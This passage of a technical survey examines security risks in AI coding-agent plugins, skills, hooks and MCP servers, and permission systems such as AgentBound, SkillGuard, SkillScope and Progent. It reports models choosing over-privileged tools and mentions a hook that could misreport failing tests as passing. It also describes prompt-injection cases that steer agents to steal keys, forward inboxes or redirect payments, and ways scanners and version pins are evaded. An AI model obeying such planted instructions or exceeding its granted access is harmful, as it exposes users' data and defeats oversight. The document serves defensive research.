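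Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that malware related to Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, already adds session-start hooks to Claude Code's settings. The settings are separate from the infected package, so the hook can remain after the user uninstalls the package.

### What scanners find before installation

Many marketplaces and companies scan modules before anyone installs them. Li and colleagues tested three static scanners, which examine files without running them, on 40 malicious plugin bundles and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, detected none of the malicious bundles. Semgrep, a code-analysis tool the researchers set up with five generic rules, detected 19. HookPolicy, a set of eight rules they wrote specifically for hooks, detected 20.

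Together, the three scanners detected 21 of the 40 malicious bundles and missed 19, or 47.5%. Semgrep and HookPolicy caught 18 of the same bundles, so running both was hardly better than running one. None of the scanners raised a false alarm, although the harmless bundles were simple and synthetic. Li and colleagues did not test specialised commercial products, and a stronger scanner may well exist. But detection is difficult for any scanner, because reading an environment variable or contacting a server is often legitimate.

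Attackers can also disguise their code. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which most disguised skills evaded most of the scanners tested. The researchers built an alternative, SkillDetonate, which runs a skill in a sandbox and checks for suspicious actions, such as reading a credential and then sending it somewhere. According to Help Net Security, it caught 87% of real malicious skills. In a synthetic test, it caught 97% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate near 2%.

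That is much better than the static scanners did on hooks, though the two tests used different samples. A trial run at installation still covers only the version tested and what it does during the trial. HookPry's hooks behave harmlessly until certain conditions are met, so a short trial might record nothing unusual.

### How common malicious modules are

Several security companies have counted malicious skills, and their results depend heavily on what they count. ESET scanned nearly 900,000 skills and classed more than 25,000 as suspicious and over 3,000 as malicious, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). Between March and May, the number of malicious skills ESET found rose from about 600 to over 3,000. The number it scanned rose much faster, from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from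 about 1% to about 0.3%.

Trent cites a study of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed only 157 as malicious, more than half of them from one attacker. He also cites the security company Snyk, which found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of the skills it examined. Snyk's critical issues include exposed secrets, which may be honest mistakes, so the 13.4% figure doesn't measure how many skills are malicious.

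Counts of single campaigns are easier to interpret. The ClawHavoc campaign placed more than 300 malicious skills on a single marketplace, according to Help Net Security. *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a larger campaign. The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious repositories in it, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. When Island asked Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT to find new add-ons, all three found some of these repositories without being given a link. In one run, Claude Code recommended a legitimate project but also passed on the installation steps of a malicious one.

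These figures cover skills, servers and repositories, so they don't measure how many malicious hooks are in circulation. They include a real case of the delayed attack that HookPry simulates. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that researchers at Zenity Labs had found attackers cloning existing skills and later adding code that steals credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although a download does not always mean a victim.

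### Pinning a reviewed version

A review covers one version of a plugin, and later updates may change the code. According to Red Hat, Claude Code's plugin updates are unverified, so anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its main branch contains at that moment. Some marketplaces and companies address this by pinning. Git, which most developers use to track versions of code, gives each saved version an identifier calculated from its contents. The marketplace records the identifier of the version that passed review, and the agent is supposed to install only that version.

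In September, *Plugin4Shell*, published by AIR, which sells security products for agents, disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version from git but never checked which version they received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how git looks up names to supply different code while the pin still appeared to hold. This is a failure of complete mediation, because the agents checked the name of the version and not the code they were about to run.

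Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, which makes the flaw worse. When the marketplace moves the pin to a newer reviewed version, the agent fetches the plugin again. The attacker's code can then reach people who installed the plugin long before, without their clicking anything.

The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either by publishing the plugin or by taking over someone else's repository. AIR reports from earlier research that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. It calls the chain "proven end to end", although it demonstrated the takeovers and the pinning flaw separately. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, which is doubtful because Donenfeld and Vanunu had described their findings as supply-chain risks seven months earlier.

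AIR told the four vendors about the flaw in June. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by mid-September. Google has retired Gemini CLI without fixing the flaw and advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

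GitHub replied that its hosting service already blocks the misleading names the attack relies on, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. A marketplace could protect Copilot users by listing only plugins from hosts that block such names, but AIR notes that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not help with Gemini CLI, where the flaw takes a different form. The complete fix has to be in the agent, because only the agent can compare the code it received with the pin.

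### When the reviewed file stays the same

Even a working pin protects only what is inside the package. AIR demonstrated this in June with a skill advertised as a way to build landing pages using Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill's instructions directed the agent to documentation at an address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first, the address led to the real Stitch documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page and could then give their agents new instructions.

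Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*, a German account, explains that the scanners analysed the submitted package and did not follow what the link would later deliver. The skill also gained credibility from a GitHub skill collection with about 36,000 stars. AIR submitted it to the collection, whose maintainers accepted it within days, and AIR then advertised it on Instagram.

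AIR says it "seized control of over 26,000 agents". The demonstration collected only users' e-mail addresses, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the number. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) retraces the story through public GitHub records, including the submission, its review and the skill file, and marks which claims are AIR's own. The central point doesn't depend on the number, because the review took place before the page changed.

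Re-approval of changed hooks would not have helped either, since the skill's text stayed the same and the attack needed no hook. A rule limiting the agent to named hosts could have blocked the page, but only if the rule left out the page's host. The person writing the rule would have seen a link that, at the time of the review, still led to the documentation for the tool the skill was meant to use.

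## Permissions declared in a manifest

The rule that limits a module to certain hosts can come from the module's author, who knows best which hosts it contacts. Researchers have built systems for MCP servers and skills in which the author lists the module's permissions in a manifest, as developers do for phone apps.

### How much access MCP servers use

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2025) measured this need by scanning the source code of 2,562 MCP servers from a public directory for calls to sensitive functions, such as those that open files or start other programs. (This is not the team behind HookPry.) The scanner never ran the servers, and it skipped the third-party libraries they use.

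It found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions such as starting a program in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 (24%) and low-level memory functions in 25 (1%).

Li, Li and colleagues conclude that MCP servers often have excessive privileges, but they didn't compare each server's access with what its job requires. Instead, they examined three servers by hand. One publishes blog posts by running git commands built from unchecked input, so an attacker could add their own commands. Another posts to X, and its operator could secretly change the posts. That is a risk, but posting is the server's job, so the privilege isn't excessive.

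The scan found no file functions in 1,949 servers, but any of them that runs locally with the user's access could still open the user's files. The number of servers that never access files is probably lower than 1,949, since some will do so through libraries the scan skipped.

Li, Li and colleagues also claim that unpopular servers use dangerous functions more aggressively, citing 1,837 calls from servers with at most ten stars on GitHub. But their totals for the star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers they studied, so they evidently counted servers, not calls. Read that way, the data show the opposite. System functions appear in 45% of servers with at most ten stars and in 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000. Popular projects tend to have more code, which may explain the difference.

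### AgentBound's manifest and container

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) describe a manifest for MCP servers and an engine that enforces it. To choose the permissions a manifest can declare, they collected 16 uses of AI agents from the research literature and matched each to Android permissions. They then dropped permissions tied to phone hardware and added some that desktop programs need, for a total of 18.

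| Category | Permissions |
| :- | :- |
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, read the clipboard, write to it |

The paper's running example is an agent that documents a code repository using two servers, one for files and one for fetching web pages. Each server comes with a JSON manifest containing a short English description and a list of permissions. The file server declares `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.filesystem.write`, and the web server declares `mcp.ac.network.client`.

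These permissions don't name a specific folder or site. When the agent first runs, it must turn them into run-time permissions for specific resources, which the user has to approve. In the example, the user lets the file server read the code folder and write to one README file, and lets the web server contact one documentation site. If the agent requests anything outside the manifest, such as an environment variable, the engine aborts the run. An author whose server only contacts one address can put that address in the manifest, but the user must approve details that can change, such as a different folder, on each run.

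The engine then starts each server in its own Docker container, an isolated environment with no access by default. It makes only the approved folders visible, sets only the approved environment variables and uses a firewall to allow only the approved hosts. The server's code needs no changes. However, the engine installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so any script that runs during installation has open network access.

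An attacker might change a tool's description to instruct the model to empty every file it reads and send the contents to an outside address. The model may follow these instructions, but the file server can't write to the code folder and the web server can't reach the address.

### Writing manifests for existing servers

Existing servers have no manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them. For each server, GPT-5 mini drafted five manifests from the code and documentation, and GPT-5 merged them into one. Processing 296 popular servers cost about $99, including a second run with Android's own vocabulary for comparison.

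The generated manifests list outgoing connections for 83.1% of servers, environment variable reads for 79.6% and file reads for 74.1%. The figure for file reads is about three times the share that Li, Li and colleagues found. Their scan covered many small projects and ignored libraries, which probably explains much of the gap.

Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. Developers accepted 17, rejected 4 and were still discussing 4, and the other 71 never replied. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is therefore 17 out of 21, and with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. No developer pointed out a missing permission, which the paper reports as 100% recall. But developers who accepted a manifest with a brief "looks right" may not have checked for omissions.

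Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 permissions (96.4%), but this counts permissions that both versions left out as agreement. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers. According to the paper, most disagreements were permissions that the generator had missed. A missing permission can stop a server from working, while an extra one gives it access it doesn't need.

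### What the container stopped

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH key, a private key for logging in to other machines. It succeeded when run normally. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it, and with file limits in place, it couldn't read the key.

They then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The engine stopped eight, missed five and stopped part of one that combined several attacks. One maps server secretly switched from Google's address to another, but the attack failed because the container allowed only Google's address.

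In one of the missed attacks, the description of a server that tells the time contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, made with another server's wallet tool, to an address the attacker chose. Neither server exceeded its permissions. Another missed attack hid database commands in ordinary input to a server that needs access to its database. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent misuse that stays within the policy. Their threat model also excludes attacks that only change the model's reasoning or output, so the results provide little evidence about those.

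The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup. After that, common operations took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

### SkillGuard's permissions for skills

A skill has no process to put in a container, so *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) checks the tool calls an agent makes while using the skill. It has permissions for 21 kinds of object in eight groups: storage, code repositories, network, execution, hardware, system settings, secrets and the agent ecosystem. The last group covers tools, subagents, text loaded into the model's input and the agent's own policies.

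Each permission has a protection level. Reading source code and fetching a web page are "normal". Writing a file and posting data to the web are "dangerous". Calling an external service and installing a hook are "system". A fourth level, "redact", applies to secrets such as API keys.

An entry in a skill's manifest names a permission and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it, or ask the user to confirm it. The entry can also include constraints, such as a list of permitted folders or a pattern of forbidden shell commands. When the agent loads the skill, SkillGuard adds these entries to a record of the session's state, which also holds the workspace's default permissions and any approvals from the user. Each entry in the record includes its source.

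SkillGuard consists of hooks. Before each tool call, it translates the call into one of its permissions and looks for a matching manifest entry whose constraints fit. If the entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it. Approval for the session keeps the original constraints, so approving a write in the project folder doesn't allow writes in other folders. Pan and colleagues describe undeclared actions inconsistently. They write in one passage that the user decides and in another that SkillGuard blocks the action, as it did in their experiments.

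Shell commands need an extra step because one command can do many things. SkillGuard starts a small read-only agent that examines the command and any scripts it calls, then lists the permissions they need. In one test, an altered skill for editing Word documents included an instruction to run a supposed backup script that would send the document to an outside server. The read-only agent found that the script posts to the web, which the skill's manifest didn't declare, so SkillGuard blocked it.

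SkillGuard blocks commands that it can't analyse. If the program itself crashed, though, Claude Code's default for failed hooks would let the call continue.

### How well SkillGuard worked

Pan and colleagues first checked whether their vocabulary covers what real skills do. Two of them read 1,260 skills from a public marketplace and marked each instruction to act on a particular resource. They found such instructions in 784 skills, and 1,407 of the 1,408 objects involved fitted the vocabulary. This good coverage doesn't show that the permissions are fine-grained enough to separate harmful actions from legitimate ones.

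They then tested 50 cases from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing malicious instructions. Some of these instructions blend in with the skill's normal work ("contextual" attacks), while others are obvious. Two authors wrote the manifests by hand from the safe versions. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task. The table gives results without and then with SkillGuard, and its task completion figures come from the contextual attacks.

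| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

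SkillGuard prevented many of the attacks, but contextual attacks still succeeded more than half as often as they did without it. The test approved every confirmation that a manifest required, so a careful user might have stopped more. On Codex, the number of completed tasks fell from 40 out of 41 to 32, which seems larger than the "slight" loss Pan and colleagues describe. They suggest that the manifests lacked permissions for some legitimate steps.

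Token use, which measures how much text the models process, rose by 24.7% on average. Run time depended on how each agent reacted to a refusal. Codex looked for another plan and took almost twice as long, while Claude Code tended to stop, so its average run fell from 338 seconds to 193.

### The intersection rule

In AgentBound, a server can use a resource only if both its manifest and the user allow it. The harness or the organisation that runs it may have a policy too, which gives a general rule. Let *D* be the set of operations that a module declares, *G* the set that the user grants and *P* the set that the host's policy permits. Each element pairs an operation with a resource, such as reading a particular folder. The module's effective scope *E* is then

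*E* = *D* ∩ *G* ∩ *P*

The module may perform an operation only if the author, the user and the host all include it in their sets of permitted operations. Each of the three can narrow the module's scope, but none can widen it alone.

A short manifest for the release-notes plugin might look like this in SkillGuard's syntax:

```json
{
  "skill_metadata": { "name": "release-notes", "version": "1.0" },
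  "permissions": [
    { "capability": "file.read", "effect": "allow",
      "constraints": { "workspace_only": true } },
    { "capability": "web.post", "effect": "confirm",
      "constraints": { "resource_scope": [
        "tracker.example.com", "stats.example.com" ] } }
  ]
}
```

The host names are an addition to the version Pan and colleagues tested, which they say still needed limits on domains. In this example, the module's author wants it to post to the issue tracker and to a server that collects usage statistics. The user agrees only to the tracker, and the company's policy forbids reading the project's password file.

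| Operation | Declared | Granted by the user | Permitted by the host | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read the project's source files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the project's password file | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Post to the issue tracker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Post to the statistics server | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Run a shell command | No | No | Yes | Blocked |

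The rule also determines which operations an update can add. If version 1.1 declares a larger set *D*′, the module gains only the new operations that the user and the host already allow, (*D*′ \ *D*) ∩ *G* ∩ *P*. If the user granted only what version 1.0 requested, this set is empty, and the module gains nothing unless the user approves more. If the user clicked "allow all network access", the update can add any network host that the policy permits. Grants should therefore name specific resources.

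According to OpenClaw's *Prompt and session hooks*, a plugin can return a list of tools to offer the model for the current turn, but the list can only remove tools from those OpenClaw already allows. If several plugins return lists, only the tools on every list remain. Hooks that run before a tool call have a similar limit. According to *Tool call policy hooks*, they can veto the call but can't override the sandbox or approval rules.

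SkillGuard follows the rule less strictly. It keeps the entries from all loaded skills in one session record and allows an action if any eligible entry matches. A tool call doesn't identify the skill that prompted it. If the agent has loaded both the release-notes skill and an email skill, instructions in one could probably use permissions that only the other declared.

### Rights that hooks need

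The tidying hook needs no access to files or hosts, so its AgentBound manifest could be empty. But the hook could still report failing tests to the model as passing. A useful manifest for hooks would also list permissions to read the conversation, add text to the prompt and rewrite a tool's result.

SkillGuard has part of this vocabulary, with permissions for loading outside text into the model's input, changing the agent's policy and installing hooks. But the researchers marked context as the object of an instruction in only two of 1,408 cases, although every skill adds its own instructions to the model's input. The permission for loading text therefore seems to cover further material that a skill brings in, not the skill's main text.

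OpenClaw comes closest with two settings for each plugin. `allowConversationAccess` controls whether a plugin that doesn't ship with OpenClaw can read raw conversation content through hooks, and the user must turn it on. `allowPromptInjection` controls whether a plugin can change the prompt, which plugins can do unless the user sets it to false. This setting doesn't distinguish between a plugin that adds one line of context and one that replaces the whole system prompt.

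A permission tied to named hooks can easily miss another route to the same data. OpenClaw has gradually extended the conversation setting to more hooks. In April, it required the setting for three. By July, OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* listed seven but left out `before_prompt_build`, which receives the session's messages. As documented then, a plugin without conversation access could read the conversation by registering for that hook. The September list includes it.

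A plugin without conversation access can still use `before_tool_call`, which receives each tool's arguments. If the model sends an email, those arguments would normally include the email's text.

OpenClaw also has a `tool_result_persist` hook that can replace a tool's result in the session's transcript, but OpenClaw's configuration reference lists no setting for the right to do this. The table compares the three systems on rights specific to hooks.

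| Right | AgentBound | SkillGuard | OpenClaw |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read the conversation | None | None | Per-plugin setting, off by default for outside plugins |
| Add text to the prompt | None | Permission to load outside text | Per-plugin setting, on by default |
| Rewrite a tool's result | None | None | A hook can do it, with no separate setting |
| Install a hook | None | Separate permission | No separate setting in its hook options |

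The user sets OpenClaw's settings in its configuration, so they aren't a manifest either. They limit only what OpenClaw gives a plugin through its hooks. The plugin's code runs inside OpenClaw's process, so a malicious plugin could look for the same conversation in memory or on disk. The manifest in a Hermes hook doesn't confine the hook's code either.

For the tidying hook, a good manifest would request permission to rewrite only the results of one test command. The harness could then block the hook from rewriting the result of a security scan, but it still couldn't tell whether the hook's summary of the test log was accurate.

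### Authors who declare too much

Manifests rely on authors to request few permissions. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells plugin authors to request only the scopes, storage and network access they need, but authors have a reason to request more, since users complain about a missing permission and rarely notice an extra one. The tasks that Codex failed to complete under SkillGuard suggest that a narrow manifest can prevent an agent from finishing its work.

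Broad categories make this worse. If more than four in five popular servers need outgoing connections, a manifest that lists only "network" gives a reviewer almost no information. One developer who reviewed a manifest for Bühler and colleagues objected that it let the server read all environment variables when it needed only a few. Bühler and colleagues reply that the user approves specific variables at run time. That works if the user can judge which variables a server needs, but the developer can usually judge this better. It would help if the developer named them in the manifest, which AgentBound permits for details that never change.

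Pan and colleagues likewise suggest adding limits on domains and addresses. These would have stopped a skill from sending data to an unfamiliar server, but not one attack in their tests, an instruction for an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outsider, because the forwarded mail goes through the same service as the user's legitimate mail. Another attack, an instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document, required only the read and write access to the document that any editing skill needs.

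### Tools added after approval

An MCP server can change its list of tools after a user has approved it. Suppose the release-notes server offers `create_note` and later adds `delete_project`. Both tools contact the issue tracker, so a permission that names only the host also covers `delete_project`.

OpenClaw lets users filter a server's tools by name. An `include` list of exact names blocks a tool added later, such as `delete_project`. An `exclude` list written before the tool existed lets it through, as does a pattern that matches every name. When a server announces a change, OpenClaw discards its stored copy of the tool list, so the model can receive the new tools without the user doing anything. An exact list of names doesn't protect against a server that changes what `create_note` does but keeps its name.

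AgentBound instead applies its limits to the server's process, so a new tool runs in the same container and gets no access to new folders or hosts. In one test, a weather server changed a tool's description after several calls and told the agent to read a configuration file containing API keys, and the container blocked the read. But a container on the user's machine can't limit a server that runs elsewhere, and it can't distinguish creating a note from deleting a project when both requests go to an approved host.

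Another option is to ask for approval again after every update. The gateway clawpatrol, whose plugins declare their capabilities in code, requires the operator to approve any plugin that requests full access to the host before it can run, and again after each upgrade. But it trusts network capabilities the first time a plugin uses them. Reserving repeated approval for the most dangerous permission reduces prompts, but for the release-notes plugin, a new network destination might be the change that matters most.

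### Needs that depend on the request

Li, Li and colleagues doubt that a fixed list can suit MCP servers. A phone app usually has a clear purpose, while a server may do whatever an agent asks of it, so its author can't know in advance which folder or site it will need. A file server might need access to one project's folder today and another's tomorrow. They suggest granting permissions when they are needed, based on the user's request, but they don't build a system that does this. Such a system would have to work out from ordinary language which resources a task requires.

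The manifest systems partly address this by separating the kind of access from the particular resource. AgentBound's file server always declares that it reads files, and the user chooses the folder for each run. Some developers who reviewed AgentBound's manifests also asked for optional permissions, so that a server could run with less access when a user didn't need every feature. SkillGuard can ask the user about an action that is harmless in one task and risky in another.

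The scope declared in a manifest doesn't change with the user's task. If the user asks only for a draft of the release notes, the plugin doesn't need to post anything, but its manifest still includes permission to post to the tracker. A scope set for each task could leave that permission out.

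## Permissions fitted to the task, and who approves them

A module usually holds a permission all the time, even if it needs it for only one job in twenty. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If its user logs in with an older type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two of these tools, both read-only.

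An attacker can exploit permissions that an agent's task doesn't require. In 2025, Invariant Labs reported that an instruction planted in a public repository could steer an agent with such permissions into reading its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But that token would be too narrow if the user next asked the agent to fix a failing build, which needs write access, or to work on a different repository.

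The intersection rule for manifests can take this into account. Let *T* be the set of operations that the current request needs. The module's effective scope is then

*E* = *D* ∩ *G* ∩ *P* ∩ *T*

The author, the user and the host can write down *D*, *G* and *P* in advance, but *T* changes with every request, so something has to infer it each time.

### SkillScope's test of each action

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, built a program that makes this inference for skills. One example is deep-work, a skill that tracks periods of concentrated work. The agent only needs to read local records to show a graph of the last seven days, but the skill's instructions also tell it to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect and send details of the computer and its command history.

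SkillScope looks only at sensitive types of action, such as reading private data, sending data out or running a command. It classes such an action *a* as over-privileged for a request *p* if

¬Auth(*a*, *p*) ∨ Unnec(*a*, *p*)

An action is over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it or if the agent can complete the task without it. For example, searching the developer's files for a tracker password might help the agent post the release notes, but it would still be over-privileged because nobody authorised it.

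To find these actions, SkillScope turns the skill into a graph. Each action becomes a node with three parts: its origin (instructions or code), an operation and an object, as in ⟨instruction, send, report⟩. Conditions such as "if the build fails" get separate nodes. Arrows show the order of steps, the flow of data, and the points where an instruction starts a script and gets its output. A parser extracts the actions in scripts, while a language model helps extract those in the written instructions.

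A model then compares each action with the skill's declared purpose and flags the doubtful ones. SkillScope traces each route through the graph to a doubtful action and has a model write a user request to match it. If a request needs a repository or a document, SkillScope makes a small artificial one. It runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once intact and once without the doubtful action. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the skill still completed the task without it.

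SkillScope adds a condition to the skill's instructions so that the agent sends the report to Telegram only when the user asks for that. Deleting every action that fails the test would break the skill for users who do want their report sent there. Where a script mixes several jobs, SkillScope splits it into separate scripts and leaves the model to pick the right one.

### How accurate it was

Wu and colleagues hand-labelled 200 real skills, half of which were over-privileged. SkillScope identified 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100, for an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 94.53%. The best of six existing scanners scored 86.87%, but these scanners look for malicious skills rather than over-privileged ones.

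SkillScope flagged over-privileged actions in 6,590 (9.6%) of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. In a manual check of 300 of these, weighted to represent the whole group, about 94% were correct. Many of the skill developers were probably just careless. The over-privileged actions came from written instructions in 5,541 skills and from scripts in 1,498, with some overlap.

In the labelled set, the added conditions cut cases of over-privileged action during a task from 472 to 54. The agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with 144 when Wu and colleagues removed the actions entirely. However, they appear to have tested the conditions on the same requests from which SkillScope derived them, so the conditions may work less well on new requests.

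The conditions are also only text. Wu and colleagues chose this because people phrase the same request in many ways, and a fixed rule in code would miss some phrasings. But the model must then decide whether a condition applies, and they found that surrounding text sometimes caused the agent to overlook one. Injected text claiming that the user wants the report shared might well have the same effect.

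### Progent's rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces permissions outside the model. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids matching calls. A condition can be a fixed value, a wildcard or a text pattern. Progent checks every tool call against the policy and blocks any call that matches no rule.

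Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. From this request, a language model writes a first policy that allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the language model proposes three more rules, which allow the agent to read 20 recent emails, look up the user's Slack details, and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the language model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call.

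The injected text could also persuade the language model to add such a rule. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows, a change to *P*′ is a narrowing when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent automatically applies changes that narrow an agent's permissions and requires approval for changes that expand them. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions in formal logic, compares the old and new permissions, so the wording of an email can't affect how a change is classified. A change that removes one permission and adds another must count as an expansion, or an attacker could trade a useless permission for a dangerous one.

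Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two standard benchmarks of attacks on agents. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents remained about as useful on both. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

The solver can detect that a policy has grown, but it can't determine whether the first policy was right or whether an expansion is legitimate. In the example, the Slack rules and the rule for forwarding the inbox both come from text in an email, so the approver has to decide which are legitimate. Progent can also approve all expansions automatically, but this removes the protection that approval provides.

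### When the user asks only for a draft

A task-specific policy removes permissions that the release-notes plugin doesn't need for the task at hand. The plugin's standing scope lets it read the project's source files and contact the issue tracker, and its hook is allowed to rewrite test results. If the user wants only a draft, the model can show it in its reply.

| Operation | Standing scope | "Draft the notes" | "Draft the notes and post them" |
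| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read the list of merged changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read all the source files | Yes | No | No |
| Create a note in the tracker | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete a project in the tracker | Yes, if the permission names only the host | No | No |
| Rewrite test results | Yes | No | No |

Progent could enforce the rows that involve tool calls. For the last one, the harness itself would have to skip the hook.

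A request such as "Get the release notes ready for the tracker" could mean drafting the notes or posting them. If the policy allows only a draft and the user wanted the notes posted, the call to `create_note` fails and the user has to approve an expansion, which takes a few seconds. Allowing posting when the user wanted only a draft is worse, because an unfinished draft can go to everyone who follows the tracker without any prompt appearing. Whatever writes the policy should therefore leave out a permission when the request is unclear.

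SkillScope's results give a rough idea of how often a model makes such mistakes. Its final judge missed 35 of 507 over-privileged actions (7%) and wrongly flagged 33 of 230 legitimate ones (14%). These errors also include cases where the judge misjudged whether an action was necessary.

### Privilege as a cost

Neither system shows the model which of its permitted actions uses the least authority. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time. Borrowing uses up a budget that slowly refills, and the model can see how much of it each option would use before choosing. The agent's owner sets an outer limit on what the agent can borrow. Regardless of the budget, a separate "ceiling" prevents any session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send or change things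 externally.

Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

*ρ* = *s* · Σ*w*, with *s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

Here *w* is summed over everything the agent has borrowed, counting 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination that the session has touched. An agent that has read public issues has touched one of the combination's three parts, so *s* is 1.5 and reading a repository's code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access to the public repository adds a second part and raises *s* to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

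In the worked example, an agent fixing a failing build holds read permission for six minutes, then both read and write permission for another six. This uses 93 units, including a small surcharge, whereas holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. In another example, an injected instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another. The budget runs short after eight, and the owner receives a single request covering 22 repositories. The ceiling stops the agent from publishing anything it has read. Parkinson and colleagues generated these figures with a short simulation and say they aren't an empirical result.

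The budget limits how much access the agent can hold and for how long, but copying a secret takes only seconds. The scheme also works only if the agent has no other credentials. A hook that finds a cloud key in the developer's environment variables can use it without drawing on the budget.

The ceiling could get in the way of ordinary work. If the release-notes plugin reads a private repository that includes text from outside contributors and then posts to the tracker, it does all three things the ceiling forbids in combination. Under the proposal, the owner would have to approve an exception each time, or a trusted step would have to clean the text and pass it to a separate session.

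### How often models choose the stronger tool

Parkinson and colleagues justify showing prices to the model by citing *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

Each scenario has a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three tools have low privilege and three have high privilege. The first call to each low-privilege tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The model has five turns, and the benchmark counts a case as over-privileged if the model uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege tools.

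The 30% figure therefore applies to models whose tools keep failing. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The rates vary between models, from 64.9% for the small Qwen3-8B to under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may do better.

Yang and colleagues found that training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It lowered one small model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege itself worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

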